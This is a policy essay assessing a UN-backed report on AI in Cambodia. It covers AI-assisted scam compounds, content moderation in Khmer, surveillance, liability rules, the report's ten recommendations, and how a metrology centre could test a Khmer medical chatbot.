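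The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in a threat assessment published in July 2026 that victims in East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion to scams in 2025, according to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Tabla reports that losses at least tripled from 2023. UNODC's estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion, according to JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024), but it covered only East and South-East Asia. Some of the increase may therefore come from adding Australia and New Zealand, which are both rich countries, unless UNODC adjusted for this. The totals also don't show how much of the money went to gangs in Cambodia or how much AI added to their takings.

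There is good evidence that the gangs use AI. UNODC documented their use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. UN News (2026) adds voice cloning and reports that the networks sell cybercrime tools as a service, so a gang doesn't need its own AI specialist. The often-repeated 600 per cent rise in crime-related deepfake content, which JURIST reported in 2024, is less informative because it doesn't measure victims or money, and a small starting number can easily grow sevenfold.

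Scammers can use AI at several stages of an investment scam. A worker in a scam compound sends a friendly message to a stranger, chats for weeks and then recommends a fake trading site. A language model can write the messages in fluent Japanese for a worker who speaks none. If the target asks for a video call, face-swapping software can make the worker look like the person in the profile picture. These tools let each worker deceive more people in more countries.

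The gangs still rely on forced labour. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) draws on interviews with 73 survivors from 16 countries who had been in 20 Cambodian compounds. Recruiters had lured them with false job offers, and managers threatened them with violence if they refused to scam. All 73 survivors had suffered or witnessed torture or other ill-treatment, and six women described being raped by managers or on their orders.

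### The government's campaign

In July 2025 Hun Manet acknowledged the growing threat and ordered a nationwide crackdown. The government claims to have since closed more than 250 scam centres, opened cases against 1,089 suspects and deported 13,039 foreigners. Amnesty International found evidence that in the first ten months the authorities had entered only 24 of the 86 scam compounds it had confirmed.

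Both counts can be right. A "scam centre" might be one rented floor, whereas Amnesty International counts only places where it found signs of scamming or online gambling together with human rights abuses. Amnesty also accepts that the authorities probably acted at more compounds than it could verify. The government could settle much of the dispute by publishing the location of each centre it closed and what happened to the people inside.

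Its treatment of survivors is harder to defend. Amnesty International judged that all 73 interviewees met the international definition of a trafficking victim, but none had official recognition as one. If the authorities had recognised even one such person in twenty, a random group of 73 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including no recognised victims. The interviewees weren't a random group, since people the state had helped may have had less reason to contact a rights organisation, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a working system for identifying victims.

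Amnesty International also found probable collusion between compound managers and local police. One woman, whom it calls Winta, was in a compound that the authorities had investigated in 2022. In early 2026 the managers told her that police were coming and had her driven across the country to another site. McPherson reported for Reuters that UNODC's assessment also found that the gangs exploit corruption.

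Cambodian officials have generally called such criticism exaggerated and described the country as a victim of foreign gangs. Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else’s Property* (2025) includes, as an annex, the national anti-trafficking committee's response to the organization's previous investigation. That investigation found that abuses had continued at 20 compounds after police or soldiers intervened, and that only two had shut, according to Radio Free Asia's *Amnesty accuses Cambodia of ‘gross failure’ to stop rampant abuses* (2025).

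This evidence weakens the report's proposal to include the Interior Ministry and police in AI governance. Software that traces payments or recognises a cloned voice would help honest investigators, but not if an officer warns compound managers before a raid. Closing compounds in one country can also push gangs into another, as UNODC observed in April 2025 (Scoop, *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*).

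### Fraud detection and fake faces

The report's other remedy is AI that helps banks detect fraud. The finance ministry's Techo Startup Center already runs an AI system that verifies bank customers' identities online and handles thousands of requests a month. Such systems typically compare the photo on an identity card with a live picture of the applicant. The report presents this one as a way to strengthen digital trust but doesn't discuss whether a face swap could fool it.

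Suppose the system receives 5,000 applications in a month, 50 of them with fake faces. It catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest applicants. It will stop 45 fakes and 99 honest people, so more than two-thirds of those it flags are honest. Five fakes will get through, and a gang can use each of those accounts to move stolen money. The bank therefore needs staff to review flagged cases quickly, and a second check on new accounts that suddenly receive large transfers.

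Torquato Cruz and Srun also cite Cambodia's rank of 132nd out of 182 countries in the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index as a sign of weak governance. The 2024 edition sorts countries into tiers instead of ranking them, so the figure probably comes from the 2020 edition. It is a poor guide to how well Cambodian banks could resist deepfakes now.

### Two failures in Khmer moderation

Social media companies use software to find harmful posts and people to judge the difficult ones. Torquato Cruz and Srun describe a "dual failure" in moderating Khmer posts. The software misses hate speech and disinformation because it was trained on too little Khmer slang, satire and mixed-language text. When it does flag a post, the reviewer may work for an outside contractor and not know enough about Cambodia to judge it. As a result, the companies leave harmful posts up and remove legitimate ones.

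The report cites no source for this and gives no error rates. One well-documented case supports the claim about reviewers. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech he streamed on Facebook. Users reported the video, but two human reviewers found it broke no rules. Specialists at Meta, Facebook's owner, then concluded that it broke the rules on incitement but left it up as newsworthy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews difficult moderation decisions, overruled them that June.

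The case also suggests a cause that the report leaves out. Meta's specialists understood the speech and still left it online, so better Khmer software wouldn't have changed their decision. Meta later removed the video but rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's account, and the Cambodian government barred the Board's members from the country.

One case can't show how often moderation fails, but outsiders can test part of the system. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing hate speech in Burmese, another low-resource language. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. A similar test in Khmer would be cheap. To measure wrongful removals as well, researchers would need a random sample of removed posts from the company and several Khmer speakers to judge them independently.

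The software may be getting better, since the leading language models now handle Khmer well. But a platform has to pay to run a good model on millions of posts, and Cambodia is a small market. Many Cambodians would also rather talk than type, so software that reads only text would miss much of what they share. In 2021, the news site Rest of World reported on internal documents showing that Cambodia had accounted for nearly half of the world's voice traffic on Facebook Messenger.

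### Deepfakes of women and attachment to chatbots

In one paragraph on more personal harms, the report warns that people can use generative AI to automate harassment and to make pornographic deepfakes without consent, mainly of women and girls. It gives no Cambodian figures, but the emphasis on women is reasonable. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornography made without consent, and the people in those videos were all women.

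The report's closest remedy is teaching the public to recognise AI content, which does little for victims of sexual deepfakes. A fake sexual video of a teacher can humiliate her even if every parent at the school knows it is fake. She needs the platform to remove it quickly and stop people from uploading it again. An American law passed in 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. Cambodia could adopt the same deadline and require a complaint form in Khmer.

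Torquato Cruz and Srun also worry that young Cambodians could become emotionally dependent on chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a million weekly users in Cambodia would include about 1,500 such people. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with nearly 1,000 participants, heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

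The danger chatbots pose to children is real but much less established than the danger from scams, and the report proposes nothing specific to address it. UNESCO recommends stronger child protection and notes that Cambodia already has guidelines for protecting children online. Adding chatbots to those guidelines would be a proportionate first step.

### Surveillance and demands for data

Participants in the consultations worried about "potentially intrusive data access demands by regulatory bodies". The report doesn't identify the regulators or describe any demand. It concludes that Cambodia urgently needs its privacy law, but that law would help limit such demands only if it also applied to the state. Many privacy laws restrict what companies may do with personal data but make broad exceptions for police and security agencies.

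Cambodian officials already have wide surveillance powers. The 2015 telecommunications law requires operators to give the telecommunications ministry data about their services. It also permits secret listening with the approval of a "legitimate authority", a term the Cambodian rights group LICADHO has pointed out is undefined in the law. A 2021 sub-decree provided for a National Internet Gateway that would route internet traffic through points under government control. UN human rights experts warned that the gateway would threaten privacy and free expression.

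The government postponed the gateway in February 2022 but defended the plan. The foreign ministry called the privacy fears unfounded and argued that the country had to fight online gambling, scams and other crime. The scams are real, so this argument has some force, but police can investigate a compound with a warrant for its phones and bank accounts, without a system that can monitor everybody.

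Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has for years classed Cambodia's internet as "partly free", with scores in the low forties out of 100 in editions up to 2024. These scores cover blocked websites and arrests for online speech as well as surveillance, so they don't measure AI monitoring alone.

AI could make these powers far more intrusive. Monitoring a week of phone calls by 10,000 people would once have required hundreds of listeners, but software can now transcribe the calls and pick out those that mention a strike or a land dispute. Cambodians used to have some accidental protection from this because AI models handled Khmer poorly. The colloquial speech data that the report recommends collecting would improve surveillance software as much as it would help a farming chatbot understand its users.

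The proposed national AI cloud has a similar drawback. Data kept in Phnom Penh is harder for a foreign government to obtain but easier for the Cambodian government, so a journalist investigating a Cambodian ministry might reasonably prefer to keep her notes abroad.

The report calls for rights groups to act as watchdogs, but they would first have to find out which surveillance systems the police have. UNESCO found that Cambodia still needs a specific law on access to information, so a ministry can easily refuse to answer. Investigating can also be dangerous. Amnesty International's account of the crackdown includes arrests and intimidation of journalists and rescue workers. Watchdogs would need a legal right to information and protection from retaliation, but the report doesn't propose either.

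### What impact assessments and liability rules could reach

The report's impact assessments for high-risk AI and its liability rules for developers, deployers and users would address some of these harms better than others.

A scam gang won't assess its own deepfakes, and a victim in Osaka can't realistically sue the gang. An assessment could still lead a company that sells voice cloning to require proof of the speaker's consent. Gangs could switch to free software, but that would take more effort.

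Liability would work better against businesses that the gangs depend on. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and receiver's firms splitting the cost. Cambodia could try a smaller version for payments between its own banks. Having to pay would give banks that host fraudsters' accounts a good reason to close them. But the report's list of liable parties would not cover such a bank, which may not have developed, deployed or used any AI in the fraud.

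Platforms do fit the list, because they deploy AI to recommend and moderate posts. An assessment could require Meta or TikTok to publish its moderation error rates for Khmer posts and its number of Khmer-speaking reviewers. The European Union already requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each of its official languages. Cambodia has much less bargaining power, so it would do better to ask for this together with other ASEAN members. For now, cooperation is mostly voluntary. For example, Meta and TikTok helped launch a Global Partnership Against Online Scams, according to Global Issues' *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (2026).

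Broad liability for disinformation would be dangerous in Cambodia, because officials would have a large say in what counts as false. Shortly before the July 2023 election, the telecommunications regulator ordered internet providers to block the websites of three news outlets, including Radio Free Asia. Platforms facing heavy fines would probably remove anything a ministry disliked. Cambodia could start with liability for fraudulent advertisements and sexual images posted without consent, since a court can identify both without deciding whether political claims are true.

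Assessments have the clearest role in state surveillance, because the report specifically requires them for high-risk law enforcement projects. But an interior ministry that assessed its own face recognition system in secret could approve almost anything. To prevent this, an independent body would need the power to stop the project, and the public would need to see at least a summary of the assessment.

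Liability would be a weaker safeguard against police surveillance, since people can't sue over a search of their messages if they don't know it happened. The law should require a judge's approval before police software searches someone's messages, a permanent record of who ran the search, and notice to that person once it would no longer harm an investigation.

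## The ten recommendations and how AI systems would be checked

Somebody has to write safeguards like these, pay for them and check that they work. ESCAP's report ends with ten "strategic directions", which Torquato Cruz and Srun present as an "actionable" blueprint for Cambodia. A recommendation is actionable if an official can tell from it what to do next and an outsider can later check whether the official did it. That usually requires a named body, a date, a budget and a measure of success.

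| Direction | Main action | Responsible body | Deadline | Funding | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private-sector productivity | Set up a National AI Task Force | The Task Force, once it exists | None given | Government money to expand successful pilots; no amount | None given |
| 2. Infrastructure and data | Plan digital and energy infrastructure together | None given | 2–3 years for a mature national data centre and cloud | Public-private partnerships and foreign funding; no amount | None given |
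| 3. Skills | Start a paid national AI apprenticeship | Education ministry, for faster curriculum reform only | 2030, as a vision | For research and study abroad; no source or amount | None given |
| 4. Research and development | Build a "lab-to-market" pipeline | Finance ministry and MISTI, for co-funding only | None given | Government co-funding, grants and venture capital; no amount | None given |
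| 5. Public services | Write a roadmap for AI in government and collect Khmer text | Digital Government Committee | 2030, as an aim | "Dedicated funding" for Khmer text; no source or amount | None given |
| 6. Ethics | Adopt a national AI ethics framework | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| 7. Public awareness | Run a national AI literacy campaign | None given | None given | None given | None given |
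| 8. International cooperation | Write a plan for foreign partnerships | None given | 2030, as an aspiration | Research co-funded with partners; no amount | None given |
| 9. Inclusion | Encourage low-cost AI for excluded groups | Two startup-support bodies, as examples | None given | None given | None given |
| 10. Open and verifiable AI | Promote open models; audit and certify AI systems | The National Metrology Center, by implication | None given | None given | None given |

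None of the ten recommendations specifies a sum of money or a measure of success. Only the fifth names an existing body to coordinate the whole recommendation, and the text leading up to it assigns some of the same work to a task force. The only deadline for a specific project has no starting date, so it could fall in 2027 or 2028 if counted from the report's copyright year, or in 2028 or 2029 if counted from the launch.

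The priorities are also hard to identify. The first direction is nominally about company productivity, but it also covers green AI, a national cloud and quantum-safe encryption, which protects data against future quantum computers. Torquato Cruz and Srun describe the ten directions as a logical pathway, but they aren't numbered in a logical order. Under the fifth, ministries would test AI services for fairness and security, but the ability to run such tests comes only in the tenth.

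Some of the smaller proposals are much more concrete. The report calls digitising the national archives the most critical first step towards better Khmer data, and proposes using software to read scanned pages and people to correct the results. That is enough detail for an archivist to start from, but she would still need to find funding.

The report names the finance ministry as a co-funder, so it could also have suggested roughly how much that ministry might need to pay. A study by one ministry and a UN body can't assign budgets to anyone else, and Srun's post at MISTI gives him no authority over the finance or education ministry. That is a good reason not to promise their money, but an estimate would not have committed them to spending it.

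The defence doesn't cover MISTI's own resources either. The national computing platform, the metrology centre and the department drafting a law on technology transfer all belong to MISTI, and one of the ministry's under-secretaries of state supervised the report. The report recommends clear rules for allocating the platform's limited computing time, and MISTI could have promised on its own to publish them by the end of 2026. The ten directions are a reasonable agenda for a national strategy, but most of the planning remains to be done.

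### From the laboratory to the market

The "lab-to-market" pipeline is a set of measures to help researchers and companies turn ideas into products. Its main part copies 100 Experiments, a programme run by AI Singapore. A company brings a problem, and AI Singapore helps pay for a first working version and supplies engineering and project management. The two share the risk of failure. AI Singapore has run more than 100 such projects. Torquato Cruz and Srun want Cambodian apprentices to work on similar ones for six to nine months.

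For example, the owner of a rice mill might want a camera to spot broken grains. She might not risk $40,000 on software that may never work, but she might risk $15,000 if the government paid the rest and lent her two engineers.

Engineers would be harder to find than money. Cambodia has only about 500 researchers, and apprentices need experienced people to supervise them. AI agents could write much of the software, but someone would still have to check that the camera sorts rice correctly in a dusty working mill.

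The programme would also need a measure of success that fits the report's strict definition of innovation, under which a prototype doesn't qualify until people use it. The government should therefore count the mills that still use their cameras a year after the subsidy ends, not the prototypes it paid for.

The central platform for research grants that Torquato Cruz and Srun propose is a less convincing part of the pipeline. It would include live dashboards for policymakers and AI agents that look for overlapping proposals. For about 500 researchers, one administrator with a public list of grants could probably spot most of the overlaps. Yet the report suggests this system as a flagship pilot for AI in government, and gives no specific project in health or farming the same status.

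It also suggests that startups could raise money by selling digital tokens to small investors, if regulators allowed it. Criminal gangs in Cambodia already sell fake cryptocurrency investments, and a first-time investor would have trouble telling an honest startup's tokens from a fraudulent one's.

The recommendation leaves out the draft Law on Technology Transfer, which an earlier chapter calls "a critical step" for turning research into products. The law would give public laboratories and companies a formal framework for working together. A university and a startup may never begin a project if they don't know who will own the result. Finishing the law could help them more than a dashboard would, and MISTI is already drafting it.

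### What "open" means

The tenth direction is based on the idea that Cambodians will trust AI only if they can see evidence that it works. Torquato Cruz and Srun propose open-source models, independent audits and a "Trustworthy AI Certification", which the government could make compulsory for high-risk public systems. But a model can be "open" in several ways, which help a tester differently.

| Term | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can then do |
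|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model's parameters | Run, test and adapt a fixed copy |
| Open source | The parameters, the code and a detailed account of the training data, with permission to use and change the system | Study how the developer built the model and try to build a similar one |
| Open data | A dataset, with permission to reuse it | Look for errors, gaps and test questions that have leaked into it |

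The middle row follows a definition that the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, published in 2024. Some critics find the definition too lax because developers can meet it without publishing the training data itself.

The report's example of open source is SEA-LION. Anyone can download its parameters, but several SEA-LION models are built on Google's Gemma, and Google hasn't published the text it used to train Gemma. A Cambodian tester can therefore test how these models behave but can't check everything they were trained on.

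Openness doesn't solve the "black box" problem either. The report uses that phrase for models whose reasoning even their creators can't fully explain. This is just as true of models with published parameters, because nobody can look through billions of numbers and see why a chatbot told a farmer to spray his trees.

Open weights are useful in practice because a ministry can test one copy of a model and keep using that exact copy. If a model is available only online, its developer can change it at any time and may see the test questions. But testers can still question a closed model and mark its answers, and closed models currently do best in Khmer. For a clinic, a closed model that has passed a good test may be safer than an open one that nobody has tested.

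This also weakens the report's claim that the best way to calm fears about AI eroding Cambodian culture is for Cambodians to build their own AI. A good set of test questions on Cambodian history, manners and law would cost far less than building a model. Parents and teachers could use the results to judge every model that children use, including foreign ones.

### What a measurement institute can measure

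Torquato Cruz and Srun want to base the checks on metrology, the science of measurement. Most countries have a national institute that keeps their most accurate measurement standards. An inspector checks a market scale against a reference weight. The institute checks that weight against the national kilogram, and compares the national kilogram with the international system. Metrologists call this chain traceability. They also state each measurement's uncertainty, meaning how far off it could be.

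Britain's institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), took part in the Cambodian consultations. Its position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, argues for applying the same methods to AI. An institute can't trace a chatbot's fairness score to a physical standard, because none exists, but it can supply standard datasets and agreed methods so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results.

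An institute could measure data quality by having two people recheck 500 randomly chosen labels in a training set and by comparing the data's breakdown by province with the census. It could measure accuracy by marking a system's answers to questions the developer has never seen.

Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when conditions change. If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 neatly typed questions correctly but only 70 when the same questions contain common spelling mistakes, it isn't robust. Bias here means a difference in errors between groups of people.

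### Checking a Khmer medical chatbot

Suppose the health ministry wants to offer a Khmer chatbot that tells parents whether a child with a fever needs to see a doctor that day. The numbers in this example are invented.

The testers collect 800 descriptions of sick children in the parents' own words, half from Phnom Penh and half from remote provinces. Half the children in each group are urgently ill. Two doctors separately decide the right advice for every case, and a third settles their disagreements. At two minutes a case, the first two doctors need about 53 hours in total. The testers keep the questions secret because a model trained on them could score well without being good at the task.

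| | Phnom Penh | Remote provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 200 | 200 |
| Emergencies missed | 8 (4%) | 22 (11%) |
| Likely range for the true rate | 2–8% | 7–16% |
| Mild cases | 200 | 200 |
| Families sent to a doctor needlessly | 30 (15%) | 50 (25%) |

The chatbot gives the right advice in 690 of the 800 cases, or 86 per cent. But it misses almost three times as many emergencies in the provinces, perhaps because parents there use words for symptoms that it doesn't recognise.

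The likely ranges account for chance in which cases the testers collected. A range calculated this way should include the true rate about 95 times in 100. The gap of 7 percentage points between the two places has a likely range of about 2 to 12, so it is probably real. Halving these ranges would take about four times as many cases. Asking the same questions five times would show whether the chatbot gives the same parent different advice on different days, but it wouldn't narrow the ranges much.

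The ranges don't cover every kind of error. The doctors may have been wrong about some cases, or the testers may have recruited only parents with good phones.

The testers also made half of the cases urgent so that they would have enough emergencies to count, but in ordinary use perhaps only one feverish child in 20 would be urgently ill. At that rate, if 1,000 parents in the provinces used the chatbot, it would miss five or six of the 50 emergencies and send nearly 240 of the other 950 families to a doctor unnecessarily. The ministry should compare this with how well parents decide without the chatbot. Health officials, rather than the metrologists who can measure the error rates, have to decide whether those rates are acceptable.

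Six months later, the developer installs a newer model and the testers repeat the questions. Missed emergencies fall from 30 to 24. The new version catches 16 emergencies that the old one missed, but misses 10 that the old one caught. If both versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

Ten children whom the old version would have sent to a doctor would now stay at home. Doctors should study those ten cases before the ministry accepts the update. The testers should also replace some questions for each new test, in case the developer has learned them.

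### What Cambodia's metrology centre could do now

According to MISTI's page *National Metrology Center of Cambodia*, the centre calibrates instruments that measure mass, volume, pressure, temperature and length, and checks scales and fuel dispensers. When MISTI wrote the page, the calibration laboratory was still preparing for accreditation, an outside body's confirmation of its competence, and aimed to be accredited by 2025.

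The National Metrology Center describes itself as "a least developing NMI", or national metrology institute, in *Integrating Digital Transformation on the Metrology Strategy Development Plan in Cambodia (MSDP)* (2025), a poster for a workshop in Bangkok. Its plans up to 2030 include digital calibration certificates, remote calibration and an online portal for customers. The poster doesn't list AI testing.

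The centre's staff could probably do part of the chatbot test already. Calibration requires them to follow a written procedure, keep exact records and calculate uncertainty, so they could help plan the sample, compare the groups and organise the retest. They would need doctors to write the correct answers and language specialists to judge whether the questions sound like real provincial Khmer. The University of Health Sciences and the Khmer-language laboratory at the Institute of Technology of Cambodia could supply both, and MISTI's computing platform could run a small open model. A joint trial of one chatbot therefore looks feasible in 2027. A permanent testing service would need new staff, and perhaps a clearer legal mandate than the 2009 Law on Metrology provides.

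The report says Britain's NPL has "signaled" potential support for the Cambodian centre in AI metrology, perhaps through the Asia-Pacific Metrology Programme, to which Cambodia belongs. It mentions no agreement, budget or date.

NPL is still developing its methods. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a British government procurement notice, values NPL's contract for a new AI centre at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. The work includes sharing knowledge with international partners, which could include Cambodia but doesn't commit NPL to work there. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL promises more repeatable and comparable ways of assessing AI. Cambodia could adopt those methods for much less than it would cost to develop its own.

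The help so far has been for ordinary measurement. Germany's metrology institute, PTB, has supported the Cambodian centre since 2018, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Germany Sustains Support in Advancing Cambodia’s Quality Infrastructure* (2025). Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, China Advance Cooperation in Metrology, Quality Infrastructure* reports talks about testing equipment, calibration and training. During the same visit, China's institute gave the centre three pieces of equipment, according to Cambodia Investment Review. These may well be the right priorities, since customers can lose money every day to an inaccurate scale.

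Certifying an AI system goes further than testing it. NPL thinks measurement institutes can test AI throughout its life, but that continuing checks on whether a system meets a standard are probably a job for specialised organisations or regulators. It also says most institutes lack expertise in AI's effects on society. Britain already divides the work, and its accreditation service recently approved BSI, the national standards body, to certify AI. BMTA, a measurement and testing association, called this the first such accreditation in the world.

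Cambodia could divide the work too, because it has a Department of Accreditation and an Institute of Standards. PTB describes a German-backed project in which both take part. But both bodies and the metrology centre are part of MISTI, which also promotes AI and may have paid for the system being tested. To avoid that conflict of interest, the government would need a certifier from outside the ministry, perhaps a foreign one.

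Each certificate should state which version, use and groups of people the testers covered. A certificate labeled just "trustworthy" would mislead a parent if the testers had checked only how well the chatbot books appointments.

### Progress since April 2026

At the launch, participants discussed how to move AI "from policy to implementation", according to MISTI. The most visible activity since then has been in international cooperation. Cambodia is a founding member of the AI organisation in Shanghai. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse, the UN's technology envoy also proposed in July that the country co-chair UN Open Source Week in 2027. Co-chairing the event would fit the tenth direction's support for open models, though it has little to do with testing them.

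The eighth direction calls for a plan that ties foreign partnerships to Cambodia's gaps in data, skills and infrastructure. Hul Seingheng, the under-secretary of state who supervised the report, led Cambodia's delegation to ASEAN's science committee in June. The committee discussed a science plan for 2026–2035, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to Regional STI Cooperation at 89th ASEAN COSTI Meeting* (2026). The article doesn't mention AI, and attending more meetings doesn't show that anyone has written the partnership plan.

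Some work on skills is under way. In July, Chea Vandeth told the UN envoy about digital scholarships, community technology centres and computer rooms in primary schools. These fit the third direction's aims, but they are his ministry's programmes and may have begun before the launch. Hun Manet called for investment in people in a graduation speech that month, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Prioritises Human Capital to Stay Competitive in AI Era* (2026), but the speech doesn't show that an apprenticeship programme has begun.

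In October, the prime minister encouraged another group of graduates to learn to use AI but told them "do not rely on it for decision", according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodian PM Calls for Responsible Use of AI, Warns Against Over-usage* (2026). This is close to the message of the seventh direction, which recommends a national campaign with separate lessons for students, teachers, civil servants and owners of small firms. The campaign could build on the generative AI workshops in three Cambodian cities, where a single four-hour session raised the confidence of more than 95 per cent of participants. The campaign should also test whether people can spot a false answer, since confidence without that skill could make them easier to mislead.

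The news agency's stories about these events don't mention a Task Force, a co-funding programme, an AI apprenticeship or a certificate. Ministries may be preparing them out of public view, and eight months is a short time to set up any of them. The stories don't mention the report either, so even the visible progress is weak evidence that its recommendations have had an effect.
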